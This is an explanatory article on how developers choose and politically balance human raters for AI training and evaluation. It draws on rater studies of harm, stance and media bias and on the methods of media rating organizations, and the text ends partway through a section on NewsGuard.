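# Choosing and balancing human raters for politically contested judgments in AI training

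## How human ratings shape an AI model

Developers of AI language models pay people to judge text, and use those judgments to train and test the models. In a typical task, a person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Often the person's politics hardly matters, as when one answer is a bread recipe that leaves out the flour. But on some questions, left-leaning and right-leaning people give systematically different judgments, so the developer's choice of whom to hire partly determines how the model will answer.

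### Basic terms

A *rater* is a person who judges text or model answers for training or evaluation. Research papers also call raters annotators, labelers or analysts. A *panel* is the set of raters whose judgments on an item the developer combines. A *label* is the recorded judgment, which can be a score, a category such as "harmful", or a preference between two answers. *Guidelines* are the written instructions and definitions that raters apply. A *side* is a group of raters who share a political leaning or a position on one issue, and a *balanced panel* gives the chosen sides equal numbers or equal weight.

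Three kinds of judgment cause most of the political problems in rating. *Credibility* is whether content is accurate and reliable. A rater might have to decide, for example, whether to trust a news site's report that a higher minimum wage eliminated thousands of jobs in a city. *Bias* is whether content favors a political side, as a chatbot's summary of the abortion debate would if it gave one side all the good arguments. *Harm* is whether content injures or demeans people, which a rater might have to decide about a joke that mocks immigrants.

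Harm is hard to define, even for a well-resourced team. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI first asked raters whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the output. It then asked narrower questions, such as whether the text denigrates a protected class.

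A *contested judgment* is one on which raters of different politics differ systematically. These differences are distinct from random error, which is common in rating data. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Using two datasets of human feedback, they also found that removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Before a developer treats a left–right difference as political, it therefore helps to check how often the same raters contradict themselves.

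### From one judgment to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, divides it into three steps: train a language model to answer questions, collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, then optimize the language model against the reward model. With an invented example, the path of a single judgment looks like this:

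1. The developer picks a prompt, say "Should my state require photo ID to vote?"
2. The language model writes two answers. Both contain the same accurate facts, but answer A opens with citizens who lack ID and answer B opens with election security.
3. A rater reads both, applies the guidelines and records a preference for A.
4. The developer pools this label with many thousands of others and trains a *reward model* on them. The reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out one number, the reward, which is higher for the kinds of answer that raters tended to choose.
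5. The language model writes fresh answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from where it started, because the reward model is only accurate on text that resembles its training data.

The last step doesn't require raters, so the preference about voter ID can affect answers about mail ballots or polling hours that no rater saw. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) list three generalizations of this kind in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*: from rated answers to new answers, from the chosen prompts to new prompts, and from the hired raters to a much broader population of users. A badly chosen panel makes the third generalization unreliable.

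To train InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors. The data for the reward model covered 33,000 prompts, and for each prompt a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and the team collected only one label for most comparisons to save money. The finished model hedged too much on simple questions, which the researchers suspected was because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility. InstructGPT is an old example, but developers rarely describe their rater panels in such detail. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the training process.

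Some developers skip the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* how to train the language model directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The method, known as DPO, is simpler and widely used. The choice of raters still matters, because DPO uses the same formula for preferences and learns from the same labels.

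Newer training methods reward a model for answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a math problem, but no answer key exists for whether a summary of the abortion debate is fair. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that preference data are judgments people make under instructions, in a cultural context and under time pressure, and that two reasonable raters may disagree.

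### How the makeup of a panel changes the training signal

The formula that usually connects raters' choices to rewards is the Bradley–Terry model. If rA and rB are the rewards of answers A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

The probability that a rater picks A depends only on how far A's reward exceeds B's. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. It approaches 100% as the gap widens in A's favor and zero as it widens in B's. Adding the same constant to both rewards therefore doesn't change the probability.

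Training uses the formula in reverse. The developer already knows what the raters chose, and the training procedure adjusts the rewards until the predicted probabilities fit those choices as well as possible. In the ideal case the reward gap settles at the log odds of the preference:

rA − rB = ln(share preferring A / share preferring B)

Suppose that 90% of left-leaning raters and 20% of right-leaning raters prefer answer A. In a panel that is 70% left-leaning and 30% right-leaning, support for A is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, and the reward gap is ln(0.69/0.31), or about 0.80. In a balanced panel, support is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, and the gap is about 0.20. Changing only the mix of raters makes the training signal in favor of A four times weaker. If the panel were 70% right-leaning and 30% left-leaning, the signal would favor the other answer.

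| Panel (left / right) | Raters who prefer A | Reward gap (rA − rB) | Chance that the trained model gives A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 / 30 | 69% | +0.80 | 99.97% |
| 50 / 50 | 55% | +0.20 | 88% |
| 30 / 70 | 41% | −0.36 | 3% |

The last column uses Rafailov and colleagues' formula for the ideal result of the final training step. The odds of A against B are the starting odds multiplied by exp((rA − rB)/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The column assumes a model that starts out equally likely to give either answer, and a β of 0.1. With β at 1, the model would reproduce the panel's split, giving A 69%, 55% or 41% of the time. With a weaker penalty, modest gaps turn into near-certainties. Halpern and colleagues warn that minor-looking errors in the reward model can become large in the finished model. This amplification also means a balanced panel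 does not guarantee a balanced model, and here it yields one that gives the left's preferred answer 88% of the time.

Real training departs from this arithmetic in several ways. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers reduce each item to its majority verdict before training. The 69% and the 55% then both become "A wins", and the makeup of the panel doesn't affect this item until the left-leaning share falls below about 43%, where the majority flips. When only one person labels each comparison, as was mostly the case for InstructGPT, individual items have no percentages, and the 69% can only emerge across many similar comparisons. Evidence also suggests that reward models register disagreement poorly. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that they predicted similar gaps on items that split raters and items with high agreement, even when training included every rater's label. The direction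 of the effect in the table seems safe to rely on, but developers should not expect to measure the factor of four, which the formula predicts under ideal conditions.

The standard procedure does not record which side a rater was on. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) treats the rater's identity as "hidden context" and proves that Bradley–Terry training pools raters by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each answer by its average chance of beating the alternatives. Developers who train this way are therefore using a voting rule, even if they don't realize it, and could choose a different one.

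### Testing models and calibrating AI judges

Developers also use ratings to test finished models. Ouyang and colleagues had raters compare InstructGPT with GPT-3, the older model it was built on, and the raters preferred InstructGPT's answers about 85% of the time. The team told raters to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final tests. The team also recruited a second group of raters who had produced none of the training data, and this group liked the model about as much as the first. This is some evidence that the model had not merely learned to please the raters who trained it. But both groups came from the same vendors, so the check could easily have missed a political lean they shared.

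The other use is calibrating *AI judges*, language models that score content in place of human raters. The developer compares the judge's scores with human labels on the same items and corrects the judge where they differ. In *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a course for survey researchers, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) caution that evaluation becomes circular once humans are no longer involved. A lopsided panel can do damage here too, because the developer would correct the judge toward the panel's lean.

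### Three aims of a panel

Whether 0.80 or 0.20 is the better signal depends on what the developer wants from the panel, which could include accuracy, fair representation, and acceptance by opposing sides.

If the aim is accuracy, raters are looking for a right answer, such as whether a senator said the words in a quotation. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that when raters supply evidence about facts, the developer should choose them for their expertise and may exclude people who lack it. Agreement among raters is then a reasonable sign of quality. Political balance helps only to the extent that each side catches mistakes the other would miss.

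If the goal is fair representation, the panel stands in for a population, so its proportions should match that population's. A 50/50 panel would slightly misrepresent a country that is 55% right-leaning and 45% left-leaning. Disagreement is part of what the developer wants to measure, and Coyne advises against using agreement between raters as a quality check in this case. The developer also has to specify which population it means, and at what level of detail. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other favor an option. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still matches the overall figure of 50%.

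Another standard is acceptance by opposing sides. It depends on support within each side, especially the less satisfied one, regardless of the sides' shares of the population. In the voter-ID example, Answer A wins 55% of a balanced panel but fails this standard because four in five right-leaning raters prefer the alternative. A panel for this purpose needs enough raters on each side to measure each side's approval separately. Halpern and colleagues mention a possible drawback, the classic complaint that rules favoring broad acceptability also favor bland answers.

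Raters can be chosen to check accuracy, to represent the public, or to find answers that opposing sides accept, and these aims can conflict on a single item. For example, an answer may correctly report an unemployment figure that embarrasses the governing party. Raters who look up the figure will pass it. A representative panel will show what share of the public finds the answer credible, which may be well under 100%. A panel meant to find mutually acceptable answers may mark it down because the party's supporters object. Only the first result shows whether the figure is right.

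The InstructGPT panel also stood in for the researchers. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model partly to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and they screened applicants in part by how often they agreed with the researchers. Coyne calls this "extension", because the raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. This is a coherent goal, but it fits poorly with representation. A developer who wants to learn the community's standards loses much of that information by removing raters who disagree with its staff. Coyne recommends splitting the task into separate dimensions and designing the rating process for each one. For the voter-ID answers, that could mean sending the factual claims to raters who know election law, and the question of bias to a panel that includes both sides.

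## Which judgments change with the rater's politics

Balancing a panel politically costs money because the developer has to find out raters' politics, turn away some qualified applicants and perhaps pay extra for raters from the scarcer side. Rebalancing changes the panel's result more when the sides disagree more. The shift equals the change in one side's share times the gap between the sides. In the voter-ID example, the sides were 70 percentage points apart, so moving from a 70/30 panel to a 50/50 panel shifted support by 0.2 × 70, or 14 points.

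That 70-point gap is fictional. Most of the gaps researchers have measured are much smaller, and they vary a lot with the type of judgment. Raters' politics seems to matter most for judging some kinds of harm, and very little for identifying which position a party has taken. For media bias, how much it matters depends on the exact question the developer asks.

### Harm

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 US crowd workers how offensive and how racist they found 15 short posts. Five posts were prejudiced against Black people, five were harmless messages in African American English (a dialect common among Black Americans), and five contained swearwords but attacked nobody.

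More conservative raters gave the anti-Black posts lower scores for racism, with a correlation of −0.44 (0 would mean no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). But they found the swearing more offensive (0.17) and were slightly more inclined to call the dialect posts racist (0.08, just short of statistical significance). Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation between raters that politics accounted for, which was about 19% on the anti-Black posts, 3% on the swearing and under 1% on the dialect.

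Sap and colleagues then ran a version closer to ordinary data collection, in which 173 raters judged 571 posts. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black raters judged each post. The dialect result was clearer this time, with conservatives rating posts in African American English as both more offensive and more racist. Political leaning had no significant association with ratings of the anti-Black posts, but raters' answers to a question about racist beliefs still had one. In the first study, too, racist beliefs predicted the racism ratings better than politics did (−0.57 against −0.44). Conservatism was probably in part a proxy for more specific attitudes that only some conservatives hold.

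A study of abuse directed at women suggests the opposite. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023) had 109 US workers label tweets aimed at seven public figures, including authors, journalists and activists. Each worker first sorted 15 tweets into "hate speech" and "not hate speech", then sorted another 15 into five types of hate speech and "not hate speech".

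With two options, left-leaning workers marked 28.9% of tweets as hateful and right-leaning workers marked 41.5%. With six options, the figures were 45.4% and 68.1%. Three of the researchers, one of them a specialist in anti-discrimination law, had judged 36% of the tweets hateful. Left-leaning workers matched these labels more often than right-leaning workers, 70% to 63% with two options and 69% to 54% with six. Hettiachchi and colleagues caution that the expert labels are not ground truth. The experts may also have political leanings.

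The two studies differ in several ways, any of which could reverse the direction of the result, so we can't safely conclude that the right is more sensitive to hatred of women. One difference is content, since online abuse of women is often crude and Sap and colleagues found that conservatives object more to crude language. Hettiachchi and colleagues found that workers who scored high on "benevolent sexism", roughly the belief that women need men's protection, flagged more tweets.

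The target also matters in a much larger dataset. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about 136,000 labels from 8,472 raters. For each group under attack, it compared each group of raters with all the others. It found significant differences in 900 of 1,950 combinations, though the ones it highlights concern age, religion and gender more than ideology. Raters were more sensitive to hatred of their own group in only ten of the 16 comparisons that showed a significant difference, and less sensitive in the other six.

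Careless work is another possible explanation. A worker who clicked at random would mark 50% of tweets as hateful when given two options, and 83% when five of six options are types of hate speech. Right-leaning workers in the tweet study were closer to both figures than left-leaning workers. Workers who scored lower on conscientiousness in a personality questionnaire also flagged more tweets. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers had excluded people who failed attention checks. Still, a developer should rule out carelessness before calling a gap political.

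The tasks differed as well. Sap and colleagues wanted personal reactions and gave no definition of toxicity, whereas Hettiachchi and colleagues supplied definitions and examples. In interviews, some crowd workers explained that they put the instructions above their own opinions because they feared losing pay. "You follow their rules," one of them said. The answer options seem to have mattered more than politics. Going from two options to six raised the flagged share by about 17 points among left-leaning workers and 27 among right-leaning ones, compared with a left–right gap of 13 points on the simpler task. (This comparison is rough, because the tweets were different and the six-option task always came second.)

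A more recent study also found that right-leaning raters flagged more posts, but it is weak evidence. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) had crowd workers label 1,000 posts about the 2024 US election. Workers further to the right applied the label "hate speech" more often, with a correlation of about 0.14. But there were only 34 workers, including three Republicans, so one or two unusual workers could have produced the result. The significance tests don't rule this out, because they treated the roughly 3,000 judgments as if each came from a different person.

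Which side reports more harm varies, so a developer can't correct a politically unbalanced harm panel by assuming that one side under-reports harm and adjusting the scores. The developer needs raters from both sides, at least on topics where the two sides' ratings differ a lot.

### Political stance

Labeling a stance is closer to reading comprehension. The rater decides whether a text presents a party as for or against something, and doesn't have to agree with the position. In *Whose truth is it anyway?* (2025), van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues tested whether ideology interferes with this judgment. They ran a preregistered experiment with 2,000 people in the Netherlands, then repeated it with 2,000 people in the US.

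Participants read political parties' statements on four issues and marked the party as in favor, against or taking no stance. Some saw explicit statements, such as Republicans saying that immigration should be more difficult. Others saw vague ones, such as Republicans saying that many immigrants are crossing the border. The researchers also randomly replaced the party's name with "X" for some participants. They measured ideological distance as the gap between the participant's and the party's positions on an 11-point left–right scale.

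Ideological distance from the party made practically no difference to whether people identified the stance correctly. The Dutch estimate was 0.002, and the researchers found no effect in the US. Other measures of ideology gave the same result. Ideology had small and inconsistent effects when the sentences were vague. When only "no stance" counted as correct, Dutch participants far from the party did about 10 points better than those close to it. Under a looser scoring rule that also accepted inferred stances, greater distance lowered Americans' accuracy by about 5 points.

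Vagueness mattered far more. In an exploratory analysis, vague wording cut accuracy by about 45 points when participants could see the party's name and by 30 when they couldn't. Van der Velden and colleagues' results give little support to their warning that a politically skewed team could still produce skewed labels, though it may be true for vague texts. A developer can probably do without political balance when the statements are explicit.

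*When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* (2025) is less reassuring. It covers two labeling projects, one with images from the United States and one with text from the Netherlands, and reports that labels differed significantly by raters' gender and political identity on a range of tasks. A statistically significant difference can still be too small to justify the cost of balancing the raters. But the paper's advice to record raters' characteristics for every task seems right, since doing so costs little and nobody can check for a skew without them.

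### Media bias

Partisans on opposite sides often see the same news report as slanted against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. In the classic demonstration, published in 1985, Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students the same television coverage of the 1982 massacre in two Beirut refugee camps. The pro-Israeli students thought the coverage was biased against Israel, and the pro-Arab students thought it was biased in Israel's favor.

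*Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) seems at first to contradict this. Wessel, Spinde and colleagues recruited 354 Americans whose politics roughly matched the country's. Each person rated six news articles, from a pool of 300, for four kinds of bias. On average, a rater's political orientation changed the ratings by no more than 0.10 points on a six-point scale. The definition of bias mattered more. Whether "linguistic bias" was defined by word choice, grammar or demeaning labels changed the average rating by up to 0.84 points, though the choice of definition for "political bias" changed it by only 0.19.

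The study could easily have missed a hostile media effect, so its numbers are weak evidence that a developer should spend its money on better definitions and ignore balance. Raters reported how far they agreed that an article contained political bias, but didn't have to name the side it favored. If a liberal and a conservative both answer 5 out of 6 because each thinks the article helps the other side, their scores match. The articles also came from left, center and right outlets, so if each side is harsher on the other side's outlets, those differences would cancel out in the average.

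Older evidence suggests that politics does play a part. For *MBIC*, Spinde, Rudnitckaia and colleagues (2021) had 784 Americans judge whether 1,700 news sentences were biased, with ten raters per sentence. Overall agreement was low, at 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it was higher among raters who shared an ideology, especially liberals. That is what one would expect if politics matters, but the pool was mostly liberal and the study doesn't show how often the two sides reached opposite verdicts.

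Solaiman (2025), in *BiasLab*, found something like the hostile media effect while piloting a dataset of political news. Some raters treated any criticism of Donald Trump as left-leaning, whatever the article's wording. In the full study, raters weren't asked whether an article was biased. They scored its tone toward the Republican Party and toward the Democratic Party on separate five-point scales, then chose reasons from a list, such as emotional language or the omission of one side. The same design would work for chatbot answers. Separate scales would let the developer see when left-leaning and right-leaning raters perceive opposite slants, which a single bias score hides.

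### How a real gap can predict individuals badly

Some research casts doubt on recruiting raters by group. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) used about 112,000 toxicity labels from 5,002 raters to train models that predict how a particular person will label a comment. Some models were given the rater's gender, age, education or sexual orientation, while control models were given randomly assigned groups. The real groups did not significantly improve predictions compared with random groups or no groups at all. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) found that demographic details didn't significantly improve larger language models' predictions of individual ratings either, but training on a person's own earlier ratings helped a lot.

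Neither study included politics among the attributes it tested. Orlikowski and colleagues also made it hard for any attribute to improve predictions, because all their models had already learned from each rater's own labels, about 22 per person on average. Once a developer knows how someone rated 20 comments, that person's age probably adds little information. A developer choosing among new applicants doesn't have those ratings, and Orlikowski and colleagues accept that group attributes can be useful as a starting estimate.

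More fundamentally, a gap between groups can be real even when group membership is a poor guide to individuals. The "ecological fallacy" in the paper's title is the mistake of assuming that the average of a group describes each member. The tweet study shows how far apart the two can be. With two answer options, the sides differed by 12.6 points on average, but the standard deviation within each side (the typical distance of a worker from the side's average) was 18 to 20 points. If the figures follow bell curves, which is only roughly true, a randomly chosen right-leaning worker would flag more tweets than a randomly chosen left-leaning worker about 68% of the time. A coin flip would give 50%. Only about a tenth of the variation between these workers lies between the sides, and the rest is variation among people on the same side. (Some of the rest is luck, because each worker saw only 15 tweets.)

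When a developer averages many raters' labels, their personal quirks largely cancel out, but a shared tendency does not. Under the same assumptions, a panel of 25 right-leaning workers would flag more than a panel of 25 left-leaning workers about 99% of the time. This difference matters because the model is trained on the pooled labels.

This counters the objection that group differences are too weak to matter, but it doesn't show that balance is always worth paying for. With a gap of 12.6 points, moving from a 70/30 panel to a 50/50 panel would change the share of tweets flagged by only about 2.5 points, a small fraction of the change that came with the extra answer options. A developer with a limited budget and a badly worded question should probably fix the question first.

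### Piloting before paying for balance

Published studies indicate where political gaps between raters are likely, but not how large they will be on a new task with its own guidelines. A developer can measure this more directly with a small pilot in which raters from both sides label the same items, comparing the gap between the sides with the variation within each side.

The choice of items can easily distort the result. *Activating the Annotator* (2026), a study of ambiguous hate speech, deliberately used only the hardest cases, so its estimates are an upper bound for ordinary material. It seems best to draw most pilot items at random from the material the panel will rate, add a batch of divisive ones, and keep the two sets of results separate. The divisive batch should include content likely to offend each side, since a batch of only insults to immigrants could miss a gap between left-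 and right-leaning raters on insults to Christians.

Developers should split questions that mix facts with values before rating begins. Of the five labels that Wang and colleagues tested, "speculation" was the most strongly related to ideology (0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1). Its definition covered unverified claims that people circulate for political advantage, so raters had to judge both whether a claim had support and why someone had posted it. A developer could ask about these separately. Likewise, "Is this answer about immigration and crime credible?" could become "Does the cited report contain this figure?" and "Does the answer leave out anything a fair reader would need?"

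*Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026) gives some support for splitting. Democrats, Republicans and independents labeled social media comments about COVID-19 vaccination. Their party had no detectable effect on whether they thought a commenter had received the vaccine or felt regret, but it did affect how they classified the comment's subject. Whether someone feels regret is hardly a matter of plain fact, so the line between facts and values is only a rough guide. The question with the partisan difference also had the highest overall agreement, so a developer who looked only at agreement scores would have missed the difference.

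Both sides should then rate every item under the same guidelines, without seeing one another's labels. The developer should include attention checks and show some items twice to learn how often raters contradict themselves. The table gives invented results for such a pilot. The spread is the standard deviation of raters' individual "yes" rates within a side.

| Question | Left: yes | Right: yes | Gap (points) | Spread within a side (points) | Change if a 70/30 panel becomes 50/50 (points) |
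|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the cited report contain this figure? | 91% | 90% | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Does the answer favor the Democrats? | 18% | 44% | 26 | 14 | 5.2 |
| Is the answer demeaning? (all items) | 22% | 19% | 3 | 12 | 0.6 |
| Is it demeaning? (items about immigrants) | 36% | 16% | 20 | 15 | 4.0 |
| Is it demeaning? (items about Christians) | 8% | 22% | 14 | 13 | 2.8 |

For the question about the cited report, the developer should hire raters who are good at checking sources and ignore their politics. On whether the answer favors the Democrats, the gap between left- and right-leaning raters is nearly twice the spread, which is a strong case for balancing them. On whether an answer is demeaning, left-leaning raters are harsher when it is about immigrants, and right-leaning raters are harsher when it is about Christians. These two gaps nearly cancel, so the raters' politics seem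 to matter little unless the developer separates the topics. Sap and colleagues' raters showed the same kind of reversal between anti-Black posts and swearing, so a pilot that reports only an overall average could be badly misleading.

Giorgi and colleagues offer two measures for deciding how to handle disagreement. *Prevalence* is the share of comparisons in which the two groups' labels differ. *Intensity* is how one-sided those differences are. It equals the number of times the first group is harsher minus the number of times the second is, divided by the total number of differences. Suppose left and right differ on 20 of 100 comparisons, and the left, as the first group, is harsher in 15 of them. Prevalence is then 0.20 and intensity is (15 − 5)/20, or 0.5. Giorgi and colleagues found many cases where groups disagreed often but intensity was close to zero. If intensity is also close to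 zero within each topic, balancing the raters won't help much, and the developer would do better with clearer guidelines or more raters per item.

The developer should also check whether the gap could be due to chance. One simple way is to shuffle the raters into two fake sides of the same sizes as the real ones, recalculate the gap, and repeat this a thousand times. If the fake sides often produce a gap as large as the real one, the pilot either found no political difference or had too few raters to detect one. The developer should shuffle whole raters rather than single labels, because one person's labels tend to resemble each other. This guards against the problem in Wang and colleagues' study, where a handful of people supplied all the labels from one side.

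If a gap appears on a factual question, the developer should give raters the relevant source and run the question again. If the gap closes, the two sides were probably relying on different background knowledge, and supplying the source is cheaper than recruiting a balanced panel. If gaps remain, the developer may still not need a balanced panel for every judgment. In the invented pilot, it could use one for the question about favoring the Democrats and for answers about immigrants or Christians, and choose raters for source-checking purely on skill. But a developer that wants answers opposing sides will accept needs raters from both sides even where the pilot finds no gap.

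## Trained, politically mixed panels at media rating organizations

A developer that wants raters from both sides could hire a small group, train its members well and keep them for years. Media rating organizations already work this way. They score news outlets for political slant or reliability, so their analysts face many of the same questions as people who rate a chatbot's answers, such as whether a claim is true and whether the wording favors a side.

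Two American companies, Ad Fontes Media and AllSides, reserve places on their panels for people from the left, center and right. A third company, NewsGuard, employs journalists to apply published criteria and has no political quota.

### Ad Fontes Media's three-person panels

Vanessa Otero was a patent lawyer when she drew the first Media Bias Chart as a hobby in 2016, scoring the outlets herself. She later recruited analysts with a range of political views, partly to offset her own. According to *Content Analysis Methodology Paper* (Otero, Heldebrandt and colleagues, 2026), her company now has 40 active analysts, and its panels had rated 94,600 articles and episodes by July 2026.

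Each item gets a bias score from −42 (left) to +42 (right) and a reliability score from 0 to 64. For bias, analysts consider the political positions an item advocates, its language about opponents, its choice of topics, and what it omits. For reliability, they consider whether its claims are true, whether it presents fact or opinion, and whether the headline matches the story.

Applicants report their overall political leaning and their positions on 23 topics, from gun rights to Social Security. The company also uses public quizzes and asks analysts to place their colleagues on the left, center or right. Colleagues' placements are a useful check on self-reported identity, but crowd workers who never meet couldn't provide them.

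New analysts at Ad Fontes Media get 30 to 35 hours of training, though the company's FAQ page, *Methodology*, gives figures of 35, 30 and 20 hours in different places. Once trainees rarely produce large outliers, they rate alongside two experienced analysts and their scores start to count. This process presumably makes analysts more consistent. It might also teach them to anticipate what their colleagues will accept, and a high rate of agreement can't show which has happened.

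Most ratings follow the same routine:

1. One left-leaning, one center and one right-leaning analyst join a video call, with one of them as facilitator.
2. Each analyst reads the article and scores it privately.
3. The facilitator displays all three sets of scores.
4. If the scores fall within an eight-point range on both scales, the company averages them.
5. If they don't, the analysts explain their reasoning and may change their scores.
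6. If the scores are still too far apart, a second panel rates the article.

The eight-point rule can miss a consistent gap between left- and right-leaning analysts. Suppose the left-leaning analyst scores an article's bias at −3, the center analyst at −6 and the right-leaning analyst at −9. The company records −6, and the analysts don't have to discuss the article, even if the same pattern appears on every article from a left-leaning outlet. Otero and colleagues write that scores are generally close regardless of analysts' politics, and put the standard deviation between analysts at about three points. But −3, −6 and −9 also have a standard deviation of three, so there could still be a consistent six-point gap between left and right. The company could show whether there is one by publishing separate average scores for left- and right-leaning analysts.

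Averaging protects the result if the leans are roughly symmetrical. It also limits the error from misclassifying an analyst. If the "center" analyst in this example were on the left and gave −3, the average would move only from −6 to −5.

The company's method for turning article scores into an outlet's score is harder to assess. Otero and colleagues disclose that very unreliable or strongly biased articles count extra, but keep the formula secret. They reasonably argue that an outlet that misleads readers a third of the time shouldn't get credit for the other two-thirds. But the panel's political balance has no bearing on the choice of weights, which can change an outlet's score a great deal. If an outlet has nine articles at 0 and one at −30, its plain average is −3, but counting the extreme article five times makes the average −10.7.

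### Panels and blind surveys at AllSides

AllSides rates only political bias, not reliability. It has three main methods, the second of which it announced in February (AllSides, 2026).

| | Editorial Review | Editorial Review Survey | Blind Bias Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | Six to nine trained reviewers, split equally between left, center and right | Six trained reviewers, two from each group | Members of the public (438 in December 2025) |
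| Material | Homepage, politics section, recent articles, photos and archived pages | 15 headlines and 7 full articles, drawn at random | 10 headlines and stories |
| Outlet's branding | Visible | Articles appear in their original format | Removed |
| Discussion | Yes, after a private first judgment | No | No |

In the traditional review, AllSides averages the final scores within the left, center and right groups, then averages the three results. This differs from a simple average only when the groups are different sizes. The panel can override the result by unanimous agreement. AllSides also has a smaller version of the review with three reviewers.

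AllSides first used the survey version on The Bulwark, a site founded by conservatives opposed to Donald Trump. The site scored −3.57 on a scale from −6 to +6, and AllSides moved it from Lean Right to Left. Lean Right starts at +1, so the rating moved by more than 4.5 points. Some of the shift may be a real change in the site, and some may come from the new method or the small sample of articles. Rating older Bulwark articles with the new method would help separate these explanations.

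One left reviewer and one center reviewer placed The Bulwark at Lean Left on average, while the other four placed it at Left. The reviewers disagreed only about degree, and the disagreement wasn't simply partisan, because the second left reviewer agreed with both reviewers on the right.

A center reviewer noted a left-leaning slant where an article described Trump's denial of the 2020 election result and the January 6 riot. Some of Solaiman's pilot raters likewise treated any criticism of Trump as left-leaning. A single left–right scale has no separate place for conservatives' criticism of Trump. Such labels may fairly describe which side an article helps, but a chatbot trained on them to avoid "left bias" could learn to avoid accurate statements about the 2020 election. A separate accuracy score would help prevent this.

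In AllSides' blind survey of December 2024, 761 members of the public gave the Washington Post an average score of −1.01, just inside the Lean Left range of −1.00 to −2.99. Left-leaning participants rated the paper Center, while those in the center and on the right rated it Lean Left. A slightly more left-leaning group would have produced a rating of Center from the same articles. A trained three-person panel then gave the paper −1.63, and AllSides adopted that score instead of the survey average.

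The same pattern appeared a year later in AllSides' *Rating the Bias of CBS News, Newsweek, The Daily Wire, MS NOW* (2025). Right-leaning participants rated the conservative Daily Wire Lean Right, while everyone else rated it Right. Right-leaning participants also rated The Hill, a political news site, Lean Left, while left-leaning and center participants rated it Center. Participants couldn't see the outlets' names, so this looks like a mild hostile media effect from the content itself. All groups agreed that MS NOW was on the left. However, AllSides reports these group results as categories, so a tiny difference near a cut-off can look like a real disagreement.

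AllSides says that bias is subjective and that no accurate measure of it exists. Its ratings are best understood as a summary of how a chosen mix of people perceives an outlet. This approach suits a developer who wants representation or acceptance by opposing sides, but it can't establish whether an answer is true.

### NewsGuard's journalists and criteria

NewsGuard rates reliability instead of slant. Under NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, a journalist checks a site against nine pass-fail criteria worth 100 points in total and drafts an explanation. If the site seems likely to fail any criterion, NewsGuard asks the publisher for comment. At least one senior editor and both chief executives review the result, and the published explanation names the people who worked on it.

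NewsGuard argues that its criteria are apolitical because, for example, there is no liberal or conservative way to post corrections. This is convincing for the criteria that are fairly easy to check, such as naming the owner, labeling advertisements and correcting errors. By a rough division, these account for 37.5 points, and the other 62.5 depend more on judgment. The largest criterion, worth 22 points, is whether a site publishes "false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level", and people of different politics could disagree about what is egregious or significant.

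A single judgment that a site fails the criterion on false content could lower an otherwise perfect score from 100 to 60, because that failure is also a listed reason for failing the next criterion, on gathering and presenting information responsibly, which is worth 18 points. One more failure would put the site in the range NewsGuard calls unreliable. NewsGuard accepts that pass-fail scoring makes some scores less precise, but considers partial credit impractical when people are rating thousands of sites.

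NewsGuard's ratings matter more now that the company has moved into chatbots. In May, NewsGuard (2026) upgraded its browser extension to show its scores next to the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. In June, NewsGuard (2026) launched its own chatbot, which answers only from 12,000 sources that the company rates as reliable, out of more than 36,000 it has rated. A low score, which used to be a warning that readers could ignore, now excludes a source from all of this chatbot's answers.

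### The political and legal dispute over NewsGuard

Conservative politicians and outlets, most persistently the cable channel Newsmax, accuse NewsGuard of bias against the right. Advertisers use its ratings to decide where their ads appear, so a low score can cost an outlet money. In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, now chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), accused NewsGuard of leading "collusive ad-boycotts" that censored conservative and independent media. The FTC, which enforces US antitrust law, sent the company a broad demand for documents in May 2025.

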